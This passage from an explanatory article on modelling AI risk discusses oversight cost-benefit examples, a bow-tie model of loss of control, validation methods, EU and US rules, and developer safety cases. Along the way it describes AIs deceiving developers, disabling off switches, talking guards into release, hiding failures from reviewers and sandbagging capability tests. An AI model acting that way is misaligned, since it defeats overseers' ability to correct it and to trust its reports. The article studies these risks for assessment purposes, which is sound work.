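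They conclude that each release of new software had a 0.98 probability of failure. But the left-hand side of their equation should be the average loss over all releases, including those where nothing went wrong, and the $440 million is the loss from one release that failed. A firm whose releases failed once in 1,000 times could lose just as much in one failure. The equation also uses the level of automation as if it were the probability that a failure does harm.

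Estimating the failure probability requires knowing how many releases the firm had made. If it had made 100 and only this one failed, a uniform prior would give a probability of about 0.02. An oversight system that cut the chance of a failure doing harm from 0.9 to 0.15 would then be worth about $7.5 million per release, compared with $368 million if the failure probability were 0.98, so the estimate greatly affects how much the firm should spend.

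Their second example, with invented figures, gives a more robust result. A lender uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month. The AI fails in 3 per cent of them, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. Without human review, 85 per cent of failures take effect. Review costs $100,000 a month and lowers that share to 15 per cent, which reduces monthly losses by $1.05 million. Review would pay for itself even if 78 per cent of failures still took effect, so the lender can choose it with only a rough estimate of the probability that reviewers catch a failure.

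Srivastava and Sah have not tested their model on real incidents. They estimate that a proper test would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, as well as a count of the systems in use.

### A narrow interval for loss of control

A bow-tie diagram has the feared event in the middle, a fault tree of causes on the left and an event tree of consequences on the right. One such model, posted in June 2026, gives a 12.8 per cent probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90 per cent interval of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent.

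The model has six threats, such as an AI that deceives its developers or one that disables its off switch. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. For deception, the starting probability is 0.2, and the barriers fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45:

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027

The model adds up the six results. Its simulation draws every input independently, so high values for some inputs cancel low values for others and the interval is narrow. The model's sensitivity test sets all six starting probabilities to their lowest values, then to their highest, and both results fall well outside the interval. The range is even wider if the barriers' failure probabilities also move to their published extremes.

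| What varies | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, drawn independently (90 per cent interval) | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| The six starting probabilities, moved together | 8.2% | 17.9% |
| All inputs, moved together | 4% | 30% |

The last row is an extreme case, but inputs from the same literature could easily err in the same direction. Some barriers also apply to more than one threat. Alignment techniques, for example, are a barrier against three of the six threats, and if they work worse than expected against one, they probably will against the other two.

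The central estimate also depends on the assumption that the barriers fail independently, because the model multiplies their failure probabilities. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their stated probabilities allow, deception alone would contribute 0.09 instead of 0.027, and the six threats would add up to about 38 per cent.

The result agrees with published expert estimates, but this is weak confirmation because the model's inputs come from the same body of work. Many of the inputs had no published figure, so the model's builders inferred one. They based the 0.6 chance that an AI escapes containment partly on role-playing games in which a person played the AI and tried to talk a guard into letting it out.

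The model also gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if people lose control, which is presented as a sign that safeguards would limit the damage. But the formula already multiplies the severity by the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the formula adds six consequences that can happen together.

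Even the model's ranking of safeguards may come largely from how often the modellers drew each barrier in the diagram. Changing the alignment barriers moves the total by about 10 per cent, compared with 5 or 6 per cent for international governance and 4 per cent for access controls. Alignment appears three times in the diagram, governance twice and access controls once.

### Checking models without outcomes

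Unlike flood modellers, modellers of AI catastrophe have no historical record to compare their predictions with, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of their models. Jackson and colleagues discussed this problem with 22 experts at a workshop and published their conclusions in September 2026. The experts did not agree on a validation standard, but they suggested some partial checks.

Reviewers can check whether a model's result depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well, and whether the same inputs remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. They can also examine one part of the model at a time. None of these checks shows that the model matches the world. The bow-tie model gave nearly the same answer in most of its simulation runs, but only because of how it drew the inputs.

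Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Differences between the models' results show which assumptions matter, and a result the models agree on is more credible, provided that they do not all rely on the same benchmarks and experts.

The accuracy a model needs depends on its use. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard higher. Suppose a regulator required the database agent's chance of an uncaught failure to stay below 1 in 1,000 per quarter. At the estimated failure probability of 0.00249, full review meets the limit, leaving a chance of about 0.0005. If the true failure probability were three times as high, that chance would rise to 0.0015 and exceed the limit. But if the head were choosing between full review and an automatic filter that costs the same and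 catches 60 per cent of failures, full review would leave half as many uncaught failures at either failure probability.

Ranking can still go wrong if an error affects one safeguard more than another. If agents with D hide their failures from people so well that full review catches only half of those failures, full review would miss 44 per cent of all failures. The filter would still miss 40 per cent, so it would become the better choice. An analyst who ranks safeguards needs to look hardest for errors of this kind.

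Most AI risk models leave out some pathways, so they tend to give lower bounds. If a sound lower bound is above a threshold, the system exceeds the threshold, but if it is below, the system may still exceed the threshold through a pathway that nobody modelled. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue that enforcing a threshold may require cautious upper estimates, while lower or approximate ones may be enough for setting priorities.

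### What the law asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to model and estimate the most serious risks from their most advanced models. It covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them and that experts have not agreed on any.

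California's SB 53 covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for such risks and to publish their assessments and planned safeguards. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

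The California definition specifies how severe an event must be but, unlike aviation rules, not how improbable developers must make it. Without such a limit, one developer could accept a risk of 1 in 100 and another a risk of 1 in a million, and both could call their assessments thorough. An overseer can still calculate a break-even point from the costs. A $1 million safeguard against a $1 billion harm is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than 0.1 percentage points, and deaths would justify spending more.

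### How developers argue that risk is low

Most large developers base their decisions on what a model can do, and seldom on an estimated probability of harm. They publish capability thresholds, test each new model against them, and add safeguards when it crosses one. In the threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds that developers had published. A model reached OpenAI's "high" threshold, for example, if it could carry out a whole cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target. Microsoft's threshold covered models that gave "meaningful uplift" to attackers of low or medium skill.

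When a threshold is defined by words like "meaningful", the developer has to decide whether a model has crossed it. A few thresholds were numerical. The AI company Magic set one at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework set one at a doubling of the attackers' productivity, but OpenAI later removed that threshold.

Under many frameworks, developers also measure a new model's risk against AI models that people can already use. Suppose each new model raises the risk by 20 per cent over the previous one, which the developer does not consider a meaningful increase. After ten such models, the risk is about six times as high, although no single release has crossed the threshold for a meaningful increase.

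Some developers have started to present their evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These arguments have to rely on many separate claims. If an argument depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent. Murray and colleagues note that researchers who put probabilities on safety cases have encountered this problem, and that it partly applies to their own method.

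A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that it does not tend to behave badly, or that safeguards would stop it. Murray and colleagues cite a published template for a safety case based on a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks.

An argument from limited capabilities stops working as capabilities grow. Suppose an agent with D would always try to destroy or leak the customer records. The probability of failure given D is then the probability that the agent can do so.

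| Chance that an agent with D is able to cause a failure | Overall probability of failure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | Routine monitoring |
| 0.10 | 0.0025 | Full review |
| 1 | 0.0205 | Hold back |

The probability that the agent has D and the reviewers' skill are the same in every row, but the best choice changes twice. Full review becomes better than routine monitoring when the probability that the agent is able exceeds about 0.076. If that probability starts at 0.01 and doubles every quarter, it passes this threshold after three quarters. A developer who relies on this argument should therefore state in advance which test result would invalidate it, and test often enough to anticipate that result.

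The argument also depends on tests measuring capabilities correctly. A test can understate them because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately performed badly. Either would make every risk model that uses the results underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an error would outweigh every other number in the networks if analysts included it. A claim that risk is low because capabilities are limited therefore relies on measurements that a model with a dangerous tendency would have a reason to distort.

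### How fast the numbers go out of date

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench. By October 2025, when Murray and colleagues ran their latest simulations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent. A model of cyber risk built around GPT-4o would have been badly out of date within 18 months. SaferAI's method partly avoids this problem because the experts' table covers several levels of capability, so the analyst can move to a higher row as AI models improve. But the highest row describes an AI model that solves every task, so the analyst would have to treat all models that do so as equally dangerous, however much they differ.

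The estimates for attackers without AI also go out of date. Ransom payments and the costs of an attack can change greatly from year to year, and recent figures were so scarce that SaferAI had to use data from several years. As more attackers use AI without anyone knowing, researchers will find it harder to measure what attackers can do without it.

Sometimes the diagram itself goes out of date. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills directed an AI coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work with little human supervision. A network in which success depended mainly on the human attacker's skill might have suited the years before these cases. Afterwards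 it would need new nodes and arrows, not just better estimates for the old ones.

The database example has the same problem on a smaller scale. Next to each number, the head of operations can list the events after which she should no longer rely on it.

| Number | What makes it out of date | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent has D | The developer retrains or replaces the model | Repeat the safety test and ask the experts again |
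| Probability of failure if it has D | The agent becomes more capable or gets new permissions | Repeat the capability tests and replays |
| Catch probability | The agent does more work per reviewer, or the logs change | Plant new failures |
| Cost of an uncaught failure | The database grows or holds more sensitive records | Ask the people who would bear the loss |

Each row takes work, and a large network has hundreds of such numbers. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field has enough resources to keep its risk models and tests up to date. If her budget is limited, the head would probably do better to check the seven numbers in her example after every update to the agent than to rely on a detailed network that describes the agent as it was a year ago.
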